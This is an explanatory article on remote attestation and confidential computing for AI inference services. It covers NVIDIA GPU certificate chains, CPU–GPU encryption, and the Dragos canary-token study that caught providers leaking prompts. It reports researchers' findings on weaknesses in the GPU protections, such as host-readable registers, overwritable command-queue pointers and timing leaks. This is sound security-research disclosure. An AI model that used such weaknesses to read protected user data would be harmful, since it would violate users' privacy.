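# Confidential-GPU attestation and public transparency logs for AI inference services

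## The problem of checking what runs on a remote server

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere which firmware and software it has loaded. Some companies that run AI models for customers now offer these proofs. A few also publish each release of their server software in a transparency log, a public, append-only list in which anyone can detect later alteration. Both techniques address an old problem, which is that people who use somebody else's computer can't easily check what it is running. AI services have made this problem more pressing because people now paste medical letters, source code and sometimes passwords into prompts.

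A prompt usually travels to the data centre over an encrypted connection, and the encryption ends there because the model needs the plain text to compute an answer (a step called inference). This rules out the end-to-end encryption of a messaging service, whose operator only carries data that it cannot read. The user sees only the reply, which would look much the same whether the provider ran the model it advertises or a cheaper one, and whether it deleted the prompt within a second or kept it for years.

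Outside experts also have little ability to check what a remote server runs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's server system for AI requests, describes two ways an honest no-logging policy can fail. A new version of the service may add routine logging that happens to catch user data, or a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests over many servers, may record thousands of requests wholesale while an engineer looks for a fault. Researchers would generally have no way to notice either. Open-source code does not solve this, because a phone or browser has no widely deployed way to confirm that the server runs the published version.

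### A written promise and a test of it

The usual remedy is contractual. Many providers offer "zero data retention" (ZDR), under which they do not routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) uses typical wording, stating that the company does not retain eligible customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing.

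Customers can seldom check such a promise, but in 2026 the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos found a way to catch some violations. It used canary tokens, which are secrets planted to expose anyone who uses them. From July to November, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud, so any use of them showed that someone had read the prompt. HD Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), the company's own account, reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings.

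The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew of the intrusions until Dragos told them (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026). In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tried some of the planted keys within hours. Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems, before it reached the inference servers. Some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR flag. Moore commented, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" (quoted in Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026). Dragos also thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real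 customers' requests, since the providers handled those alongside the bait.

Other leaks happened without an intruder. Sellers on an inference marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected the traffic. One of them, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in. Dragos also tested the models of an unnamed Chinese AI lab. The lab fetched the planted links in over half of the test prompts, and in roughly two-thirds of those marked for ZDR or no data collection. A fetched link by itself shows only that some machine read the prompt. The Hacker News describes another case that clearly shows storage, in which someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt.

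Many of these requests reach providers through a gateway, a company that forwards each request to a provider running the chosen model. OpenRouter, one of the larger gateways, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from ZDR eligibility (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). OpenRouter removed some endpoints only as a precaution, so the total does not show how many were at fault. It found no breach of its own systems. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter had still not named the three providers by 1 December. It is now adapting the canary method for regular use and checking network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties.

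Canaries detect only someone who uses the link or cloud key planted in a prompt. They miss a provider that stores prompts but never follows the links, or a thief who ignores the keys. Even when a canary works, the prompt has already leaked. Attestation is meant to let users check what a server is running before they send it anything.

### Hashes, keys and protected hardware

The procedure relies on a few older inventions, including the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, which can be written as 64 hexadecimal characters. It is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. Moving one comma in a thousand-page contract produces an entirely different hash, so two lawyers can confirm over the phone that they have the same text by reading 64 characters aloud.

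A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A phone that accepts only updates with its maker's signature will reject one that a criminal altered on the way. The signature shows which key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the message is true.

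The phone can use a certificate, a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain holder, to check that a public key belongs to the maker. Certificates form chains. For example, a bank's website presents a certificate signed by an intermediate authority, whose own certificate is signed by a higher authority whose key came with the user's browser. The browser checks each link until it reaches a key it already has. Chip makers certify their processors in much the same way, and the chain for a GPU (a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models) leads up to NVIDIA.

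The chain ends at a root of trust, a key or component that everyone trusts without verifying and from which they derive all other trust. For the bank's website, this is the key in the browser. For an attested server, it is typically a key inside the chip, together with the circuitry that protects it. Anyone who extracted that key could sign any statement, and no check further up the chain would reveal the forgery. The "trusted computing base" is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the guarantee, including the root of trust and the firmware that runs on top of it.

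In attestation, a measurement is a cryptographic hash of code, data or configuration that the machine records before using it. For example, a server's firmware might hash the operating system's files before loading them and store the hash where the operating system cannot overwrite it.

Knowing what a machine has loaded is of little use if its administrator can read the memory. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read any program's memory, and so can anyone who controls the operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from both the operating system and whoever controls it. A payment app could keep its signing key in a TEE so that the phone's operating system can request a signature but can't read the key.

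A confidential virtual machine (CVM) applies the idea to a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others like it. The processor encrypts the CVM's memory so that the host, the system that runs the virtual machines, cannot read it. If a hospital rented a CVM to process patient letters, a technician at the cloud company who copied the contents of the server's memory chips would get encrypted data. AMD and Intel build this function into their server processors as SEV-SNP and TDX, respectively.

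### Remote attestation step by step

Implementations differ a good deal between manufacturers, but the general procedure is this:

1. As the machine starts, each component measures the next one before handing over control. The firmware measures the boot program, which measures the operating system, and so on up to the application.
2. The hardware folds each measurement into a protected register that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice.
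3. A verifier, the party or program that will judge the evidence, sends a fresh random number.
4. The hardware puts the register values and the random number into a report and signs it with a key that chains back to the manufacturer. This signed report is the attestation.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain, and checks that the random number is the one it sent. Otherwise the operator could replay an old report from a time when the machine ran different software.
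6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes it expects for approved software. If they match, the user's device sends the prompt, and if they do not, it refuses.

The second step depends on a small piece of mathematics. Let *H* be the hash function, *m*ᵢ the measurement of the *i*-th component and *R*ᵢ the content of the register afterwards. The symbol ∥ means that one string follows the other. The register starts at zero, and the hardware updates it by the rule

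$$R_i = H(R_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

The register's final value depends on every component and the order in which they load. If a provider adds a line to its server program that writes all prompts to a disk, the program's hash changes, and so does every later value of the register. To hide the change, the provider would have to add a fake measurement that returns the register to the expected value, and finding one would require breaking the hash function. The provider also cannot send the verifier a false report, because it lacks the key in the chip.

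If the provider alone supplies the reference values, a match proves only that the server runs what the provider intended, which the user might have assumed anyway. A match is more informative when outsiders can connect the expected hash to software they have examined. Apple therefore publishes the measurements of its server code in a transparency log, and its phones and computers encrypt a request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log.

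Someone also has to run the check, and the protections have to be switched on. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) discusses a breach at Phala, a provider that sells only TEE-based inference. The breach happened during the period of the Dragos study, and the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

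### Secrecy, identity and quality

A service can be described as "confidential" and "verified" and still be unsafe. These terms conflate three questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

One question is whether the host and its administrators can read the data during processing. Memory encryption prevents this. But the hardware protects whatever program is loaded in the confidential virtual machine (CVM), even one that sends every prompt to an advertising company.

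Another question is whether the server is running the announced software, which a user can check by comparing measurements of the software with reference values. A server without encrypted memory could also measure its software and sign the result. A user would then know that the right program was running, but an administrator could still read the prompts from memory.

A signature cannot establish whether software is any good; people have to judge that by reading and testing the code. An incident in November 2026 at NEAR AI, another provider of TEE-based inference, illustrates this limit. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models, to gain the ability to execute code on one inference server. On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests in progress there, including those in confidential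 mode. Miller traces the entry to an SGLang administrative route that NEAR AI had not protected with a password, and to a second bug, in the company's own proxy, that let an outside request reach that route.

SGLang was supposed to be on that server. A measurement taken when a program loads identifies the program, whether or not it has flaws, and does not change if an attacker later takes control of it while it runs. NEAR AI itself says that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from vulnerabilities in the software inside. NEAR AI's code and configuration were public, so outsiders could look for such a flaw, but they would not necessarily find it before an attacker did.

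These distinctions separate the leaks that Dragos found. An attacker who copies traffic at a provider's front door gets only ciphertext if the user's device has encrypted the prompt to a key that exists solely inside a TEE. Catching a provider that logs prompts against its own policy requires checking both the identity and the quality of the program. Attestation establishes which program is running, and somebody must then read that program and notice the logging. If a marketplace seller offers no attestation, the user's only defence is to decline the service.

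### From Intel SGX to Apple's servers on Google Cloud

Attestation predates today's AI services. In 2015, Intel began selling processors with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let a program set aside an "enclave", a protected region of memory that the operating system could not read, and prove to a remote party what code the enclave held. The first generation reserved only 128 megabytes for all enclaves on a machine, far too little for a large language model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, followed in 2020 with Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines without permanent storage or a login for administrators. AWS's own system signs their attestations, so the customer's root of trust is AWS itself. Apple names both SGX and Nitro Enclaves as specialised exceptions to the rule that outsiders cannot match published software to a running server.

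Neither covered GPUs, so a prompt would have left the protected area when the main processor passed it to the GPU for computation. NVIDIA closed much of this gap in 2023, when it made a confidential-computing mode available on its Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs. A CVM could then check the GPU's attestation before handing over any data.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. The system used servers with Apple's own chips and combined attestation with a public log of the software. The user's device required the attested software to match the log. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud, which made it depend on other manufacturers' attestation hardware.

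Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice made TEE-based inference their selling point, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a private inference service. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle half a percent or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenRouter processes each day.

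## How an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity and firmware

The H100, NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential-computing mode, can produce a signed report that identifies the chip and the firmware and driver it is running. The report does not identify the AI model on the GPU or the program using the GPU. That information has to come from the confidential virtual machine (CVM) that controls the GPU, so a verifier needs evidence from both the GPU and the CPU.

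The server's operator, whom the design treats as a possible attacker, first switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, NVIDIA's first white paper on the feature, explains that the GPU locks its memory during this reset until its firmware has wiped it. The firmware also sets up a firewall against the host. The later steps let the CVM check that the GPU is in this state.

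### The fused key and the signed boot

Each H100 has its own private key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses on the chip during manufacture. According to Nertney, NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. Outsiders cannot confirm that the other copies were destroyed, and anyone who had one could impersonate that GPU. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the public key, which marks the chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

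When the GPU starts, several small processors inside it must load their firmware before any AI program can run. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from NVIDIA's public statements, its patents and experiments on an H100 server. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Permanent code in the chip checks the FSP's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU, starts next, followed by a security processor called SEC2. The firmware for all three must carry a valid NVIDIA signature.

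The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, the software an operating system uses to control the GPU. The driver places the firmware in unprotected memory, where the host could alter it. The FSP therefore copies the first part of the firmware and then verifies the copy's signature. If it verified the original before copying it, the host could swap the file in between. The first part then loads and verifies the rest.

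A valid signature shows only that NVIDIA released the firmware. An old version with a known security hole may have a valid signature too, so the CVM must also check which version is running.

### A signing key that depends on the firmware

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives by mixing its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware. If *s* is the secret, *m* the measurements and *f* the function that mixes them, the derivation has the form

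$$(k_{\text{private}},\, k_{\text{public}}) = \mathrm{KeyGen}(f(s, m))$$

The GPU repeats this at every full reset. The calculation has no random input, so a GPU with unchanged firmware gets the same key each time. If someone changes the firmware that *m* covers, the GPU gets a different key.

The GPU then uses its fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. This certificate contains a firmware identifier. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything a verification result can contain, includes a check that the identifier matches the report.

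An attacker who exploits a vulnerability in old firmware to steal the attestation key can forge reports, but only under a certificate for that firmware. Once NVIDIA has fixed the vulnerability, a verifier can reject the old version. Stealing the fused key would do more damage, because the attacker could certify attestation keys for any firmware.

### Five certificates and a revocation check

The attestation key's certificate is the lowest of five in a chain that ends at NVIDIA's root.

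| Certificate | What it certifies | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key for the current firmware | The GPU |
| Device identity | The fused key of this individual GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The NVIDIA authority that signs device identities | The driver |
| Model | The authority for this model of GPU | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's top-level key | The verifier's own copy |

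The driver also supplies a root certificate, but Gu and colleagues found that the verifier replaces it with a local copy. Without this step, a compromised driver could present a fake certificate chain with its own fake root.

The verifier checks the signatures up to the root. It also queries NVIDIA's online service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Each query includes a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an answer from before a revocation.

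GPU certificates need the revocation check because they practically never expire. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for its verification service, the GPU's certificate chain is valid until 31 December 9999. If someone extracted the key from such a GPU, reports forged with it would pass verification until NVIDIA learned of the theft and revoked the certificate.

### The report and its 64 records

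To request a report, the verifier sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU includes this number in the report to prevent replays, then signs the entire report with its attestation key.

The report contains 64 measurement records. Each holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, along with its size and the type of measurement. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. The records cover selected parts of the GPU's state. Hashing all of its memory would be of little use because the contents change with every job, so nobody could publish expected values.

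The verifier uses the two version numbers to fetch two reference files from NVIDIA, called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each file lists the allowed hashes and carries a signature with its own certificate chain, which the verifier checks against another local root certificate and the revocation service. The verifier then merges the two lists and compares them with the records in the report. The two files must not both supply a value for the same record. If any measurement differs from the allowed values, the GPU fails.

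If everything matches, the CVM can switch the GPU to its ready state. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until NVIDIA's attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). The bit is a safeguard for the CVM's owner. Others can't treat it as proof that the GPU passed attestation, because a CVM administrator can set it by hand without checking the report.

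The release notes also describe an exception for GPUs in developer mode, which start with the bit already on. This mode re-enables performance counters that an attacker could use to infer what a program is doing. A verifier will detect such a GPU because its attestation fails, but a CVM that skips attestation can use the GPU without detecting the mode.

### What the report leaves out

NVIDIA's list of claims (its term for the entries in a verification result) shows how narrow the evidence is. The current version has 31 claims for each GPU, including the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, and whether secure boot is on and debugging is off. Most of the others record whether the verifier's checks succeeded, such as whether the random number matched or a certificate was still valid.

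No claim identifies an AI model, its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the program that sends work to the GPU. A GPU can produce the same measurements whether it runs the model that a provider advertises or a cheaper substitute, and whether or not the server's software saves every prompt to disk.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, before the CVM receives secrets such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, but the company's release notes recommend regular attestation. A later report can show that the firmware and driver are still in the approved state, but it adds no information about the AI model.

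### Why the CPU has to take part

The program that receives prompts runs on the CPU and passes the data to the GPU. In an ordinary virtual machine, the host could read the prompts in that program's memory and copy the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU, even if the GPU's report were flawless.

For this reason, NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a CVM. Gu and colleagues point out that the CVM also has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who takes over the CVM defeats the GPU's protection as well. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an update of the earlier white paper, says that an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV is required. It recommends SEV-SNP, a version of SEV that adds protection against attacks on memory integrity.

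The CPU produces its own attestation, with measurements of the CVM. In Intel's sample result, these include a hash of the CVM's initial contents and four registers that software can extend as it loads further components. A provider can use these measurements, but not the GPU's report, to identify the program that handles the prompts.

As the driver inside the CVM loads, it performs a Diffie-Hellman key exchange with the GPU, which lets them agree on a secret key over a channel that others can read. The driver also retrieves the GPU's report while setting up this session. The CVM and the GPU can then exchange encrypted data.

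### Checking both reports together

A user could check the CPU and GPU reports separately, but Intel offers a service, Intel Trust Authority, that handles both in one request. For a server with TDX it works as follows:

1. Software in the CVM collects the CPU's report and the GPU's report, and sends both to Intel.
2. Intel verifies the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
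3. NVIDIA checks the GPU's report and returns a signed result, called a token.
4. Intel verifies the certificate behind NVIDIA's token, places the token inside one of its own, and signs the combination.
5. The customer checks Intel's signature and applies a policy, a set of rules for which results to accept.

The last step requires some care because a token can report security problems. In Intel's sample, the GPU passes every check, but the CPU's status is "OutOfDate" and the token lists six security advisories that apply to the CPU. Intel's service issued the token anyway. A customer who checks only for a valid signature would accept this machine, while a stricter policy would reject it until the operator had installed the updates.

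A token with valid reports for both the CVM and the GPU does not prove that the GPU is working for that CVM. Intel allows for the possibility that the GPU is in a different server. The link between the two depends on the driver and attestation software in the CVM, so the GPU's report is of little use to a customer who doesn't know what the CVM is running.

The companies involved are also trying to agree on a common format. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines one for combined results from TDX machines and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA wrote the document, which is still a draft.

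### Who supplies the verdict

The CVM's owner can verify the GPU locally, with a program that runs inside the CVM, or remotely, with a service from NVIDIA or Intel. The options differ mainly in who compares the report with the reference values.

| | Local verifier | NVIDIA's service | Intel's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device keys and certificates | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA for the GPU, Intel for the CPU |
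| GPU reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| GPU revocation data | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Verdict on the GPU | A program in the CVM | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, or optionally a local verifier |
| Verdict on the CPU | Needs a separate check | Not among the GPU claims | Intel |

A local verifier gives the owner a result without sending the report to anyone. NVIDIA has published the source code of its attestation tools, so the owner can also read how they check the report. A remote user has less reason to trust the result, because whoever controls the CVM could replace the verifier with a program that always approves. The user would first have to check the CVM's own measurements. The local verifier normally still contacts NVIDIA for reference files and revocation data. Nertney mentions an option for networks with no outside connection, but warns that their revocation data may be out of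 date.

NVIDIA signs the verdict from NRAS, and any user can check the signature against the company's published keys. In the design that Nertney describes, the service also stores each random number for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses the same number for the same GPU. NVIDIA can also apply its own policy, under which it may approve a GPU despite certain known mismatches, so an approval might not mean that every hash matched. Users can apply stricter rules to the token afterwards.

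According to NVIDIA's post on hardware-rooted security, NRAS checks CPU measurements along with the GPU's report. But the published GPU claims have no field for CPU measurements, and in Intel's arrangement, Intel checks the CPU.

NVIDIA recommends its remote service, NRAS, over the alternatives, as the title *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows. NVIDIA says the service runs in its own attested enclave and discloses that it collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs it checks. NVIDIA deletes this data once it no longer needs it for the service, security or troubleshooting. Still, a provider that uses NRAS gives NVIDIA a record of which GPUs it is attesting and from where.

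Intel's service adds a check by a second company, but only for the CPU. If NRAS is down, Intel issues no token. Intel can avoid this dependence on NRAS by using a local verifier, but that verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference files and revocation data. Switching between these options doesn't help a customer who suspects NVIDIA of approving bad firmware, because they all treat NVIDIA's reference values as correct.

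### Several GPUs, and the Blackwell generation

A large model may not fit in one GPU's memory, so providers often spread it over several. Every GPU in the group then has to pass attestation, because each handles some of the user's data.

On Hopper systems, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single CVM. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but leaves traffic over NVLink, the fast connection among the GPUs, unencrypted to save time. A switch with altered firmware could therefore read and copy the data that crosses it. NVIDIA says attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. An optional entry in the GPU claims lists each GPU's physical connections to the switches, which can help a verifier see whether the switches it has checked are the ones in use.

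NRAS now returns one overall verdict and a separate set of claims for each GPU or switch, according to its release notes. Intel's remote service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request. In one of Intel's examples, the first of two GPUs passes and the second fails because its driver and VBIOS versions do not match the reference files. The overall verdict is negative, but the operator can see which GPU to take out of service.

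Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode that connects up to eight Blackwell GPUs over encrypted links, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per CVM. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full encryption with driver version 590. NVIDIA's post on hardware-rooted security now lists the feature for both B200 and B300 systems.

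The attestation report changes little from Hopper to Blackwell. Intel's sample results come from Blackwell GPUs and contain the same kinds of claims about certificates, versions and measurements. The start-up sequence may differ. On Hopper, the FSP starts the GSP, but Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that lets SEC2 start it on Blackwell.

Trusted I/O would be a larger change. It is a set of standards that let a GPU read a CVM's private memory directly. A trusted component on the CPU's side would first check the GPU's identity and measurements, then pass the evidence to the CVM for a final decision. This needs support from the CPU, the GPU and the operating system. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained the first parts of this support in February 2026, and that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver did not yet use trusted I/O on either GPU generation.

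### What outsiders had to reconstruct

NVIDIA documents the parts of the procedure that customers have to use. Its white papers cover the fused key, the signed boot and the steps of remote verification, and its reference pages list every claim. It says much less about what happens inside the chip. For example, the order in which the security processors start is public only because an NVIDIA engineer posted it on a forum.

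Gu and colleagues filled in much of the rest. They modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver to record its exchanges with each processor, and observed some of NVIDIA's closed-source software by intercepting its calls to an encryption library. They extracted certificate chains and attestation reports by intercepting functions in the kernel driver and in NVIDIA's attestation tools, then compared their findings with the company's patents. Their server had eight H100 GPUs and AMD processors but did not support the multi-GPU mode, so they tested one GPU at a time. They based their account of Blackwell on documents and driver code and did not test the hardware.

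It is unclear which processor handles attestation. A talk at NVIDIA's 2023 developer conference assigned it to the FSP, while the patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues lean towards SEC2, which they say is the only processor that can read the fused key. Yet they also link that key's certificate to the permanent boot code of the GSP, and do not explain how the two fit together. They argue that the choice of processor doesn't affect security, since all of them are in the part of the GPU that users have to trust anyway. That is reasonable for a customer, who has to accept or reject the GPU as a whole, but a researcher looking for a way to steal the key would want to know which processor holds it.

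The firmware is harder for outsiders to review. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, but distributes most of the other software behind the confidential mode only in binary form or inside the GPU. When a hash in the report matches a reference value, the user learns that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released, but outsiders cannot read its source code to look for mistakes or a back door.

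## How data is protected between the CPU and the GPU, and what that costs

Once the GPU has passed attestation, the confidential virtual machine (CVM) can send it a user's prompt over PCIe, the connection between a server's processor and its add-on devices. In its design, NVIDIA assumes the operator can read and alter everything on that connection, for example with a bus analyser, a common engineering tool that sits between two components and records the traffic.

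### The route of one prompt

The prompt starts in the CVM's encrypted memory. The CPU blocks other devices from this memory, so the GPU cannot fetch the prompt directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a detour through a staging buffer (NVIDIA calls it a "bounce buffer"), an area of shared memory that the CVM, the host and the GPU can all read:

1. NVIDIA's software in the CVM encrypts the prompt and puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer.
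2. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext across PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks that nobody has changed the data, decrypts it and writes it to the GPU's protected memory.
4. The GPU's computing cores run the model on the plain text.
5. The result returns the same way, with the copy engine encrypting it and the CVM decrypting it.

The host can copy the staging buffer, but it gets only ciphertext. The GPU's firewall blocks the host from the protected area, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. According to Gu and colleagues, a GPU computing core that has used protected memory can no longer access memory outside the protected area, so a malicious program on the GPU can't simply write a prompt where the host could read it.

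The model's weights take the same route when the server loads the model, but then stay on the GPU. An individual request moves little data.

### One secret, 44 keys and a counter

The key exchange between the GPU and the CVM's driver follows SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure sessions. The GPU System Processor (GSP) handles the GPU's side of the exchange. Both sides establish the same master secret and derive the working keys from it.

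Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100. Six protect messages between the CPU and the GSP, and six protect commands and data for the security processor, SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines. Each engine has one pair of keys for ordinary programs and another for the operating system's kernel, with a separate key for each direction of travel. A program therefore cannot use its own keys to decrypt the kernel's traffic.

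The copy engines use a cipher called AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It takes a key *K*, a plaintext *P* and a number called the initialization vector (IV), and produces a ciphertext *C* and an authentication tag *T*:

$$(C, T) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(\mathrm{IV}, P)$$

The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key. If the host has changed even one bit of the ciphertext, the tags differ and the receiver rejects the message.

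The IV is a counter that both ends advance after every message. The receiver uses its own count instead of accepting a number from the sender. If the host records message 500 and delivers it again after message 800, the GPU checks it using the IV for message 801, so the tag does not match and the replay fails. The counter also makes two identical prompts produce different ciphertexts, which stops the host from noticing the repetition.

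AES-GCM becomes vulnerable if the same key and IV encrypt two different messages, so the software has to replace the key before the IVs run out. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA listed key replacement as unavailable for single Blackwell GPUs and for Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In that mode, an application that runs out of IVs crashes, and the owner has to restart the CVM to get new keys. NVIDIA also warns that a host could collect large amounts of ciphertext under one key and try to break it.

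### What the host can still read from the GPU

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested how well these protections work on an H100. They used two CVMs with 64 GB of memory each, one running version 550 of NVIDIA's driver and the other running version 570. They recorded the drivers' activity and inspected the shared memory from the host.

The researchers first looked at the GPU's registers, small storage cells that software uses to read a device's status and change its settings. The host normally reaches them through a 16-megabyte window called BAR0. Confidential mode closes most of this window but leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU. They wrote a program that read the entire window in 4-byte steps, once with confidential mode off and once with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

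| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The zeros also hide the layout of the registers, because an attacker cannot tell a blocked register from an unused address. NVIDIA does not publish what most registers do, so outsiders cannot judge whether the 1,042 readable fields are harmless. A temperature reading would probably matter less than a counter that tracks the model's activity. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain what these fields do and why the host needs them. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones a host could change.

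### Six paths with different weaknesses

Gu and colleagues identified six paths for traffic between the CVM and the GPU. There are multiple paths partly because NVIDIA added encryption to older software that already moved data in different ways.

| Path | What it carries | What stayed protected | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management requests and replies | The contents | Message headers and queue positions |
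| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data that the driver reads or writes in GPU memory | The contents | Timing that depends on size |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | The contents | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified virtual memory | Data that moves automatically between CPU and GPU memory | The contents, and the integrity of set-up commands | Set-up commands, their queue and completion signals |
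| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed GPU memory | The integrity of the orders | The orders and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Prompts, weights and GPU programs | Unknown | Unknown |

The command path to the GSP leaked the most. The driver encrypts each command but leaves the information around it in plain text, including a table with the memory addresses of all the message slots. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker on the host can easily find it by checking each 4,096-byte page for one that starts with its own address. The attacker can then watch commands come and go, and can often infer the type of a command that fills more than one slot.

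The host can also overwrite the two numbers that mark the next slot to read and the next to write. Gu and colleagues think this could make the GPU skip commands, repeat them or process them out of order. They did not demonstrate a working attack, so it is unclear how much damage a host could do.

The timing leak is narrower. The researchers logged 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP over the lifetime of a CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that times them can therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but it can't learn what they contain. NVIDIA could remove the signal by making all transfers take the same time, or obscure it by adding random delays.

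SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so it has to send the completion signals for memory scrubbing and unified virtual memory setup in plain text. A host could therefore forge the signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory. The host could not alter the erasure order, because the driver signs it and SEC2 checks the signature. The same check should stop SEC2 from running the host's own commands if the host redirects it to them.

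None of these leaks exposes a prompt, a reply or the model's weights. But those travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs, and Gu and colleagues could not assess that path because the CUDA software that handles the transfers is closed-source. Its calls to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, showed that it uses keys for the copy engines and SEC2. The researchers had to infer the rest from what a secure design would require.

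In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) counted 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function, covering 8.44 GiB, while a Blackwell GPU sent 8.25 GiB of data to the CPU. Bulk data on this path therefore seems to be encrypted. The count does not establish whether CUDA also protects smaller items, such as the settings that accompany each GPU program.

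Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper mentions no reply and no fix for the exposed command data. It does describe an improvement in newer drivers, which give memory scrubbing two dedicated keys. One is still unused, and the researchers suspect NVIDIA may later use it to encrypt the scrubbing commands.

### Encryption of GPU memory and of links between GPUs

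Papers differ on what NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt beyond the PCIe link. NVIDIA's documents settle most of it.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU, over PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU, over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| The GPU's main memory | Not encrypted | NVIDIA does not list encryption |

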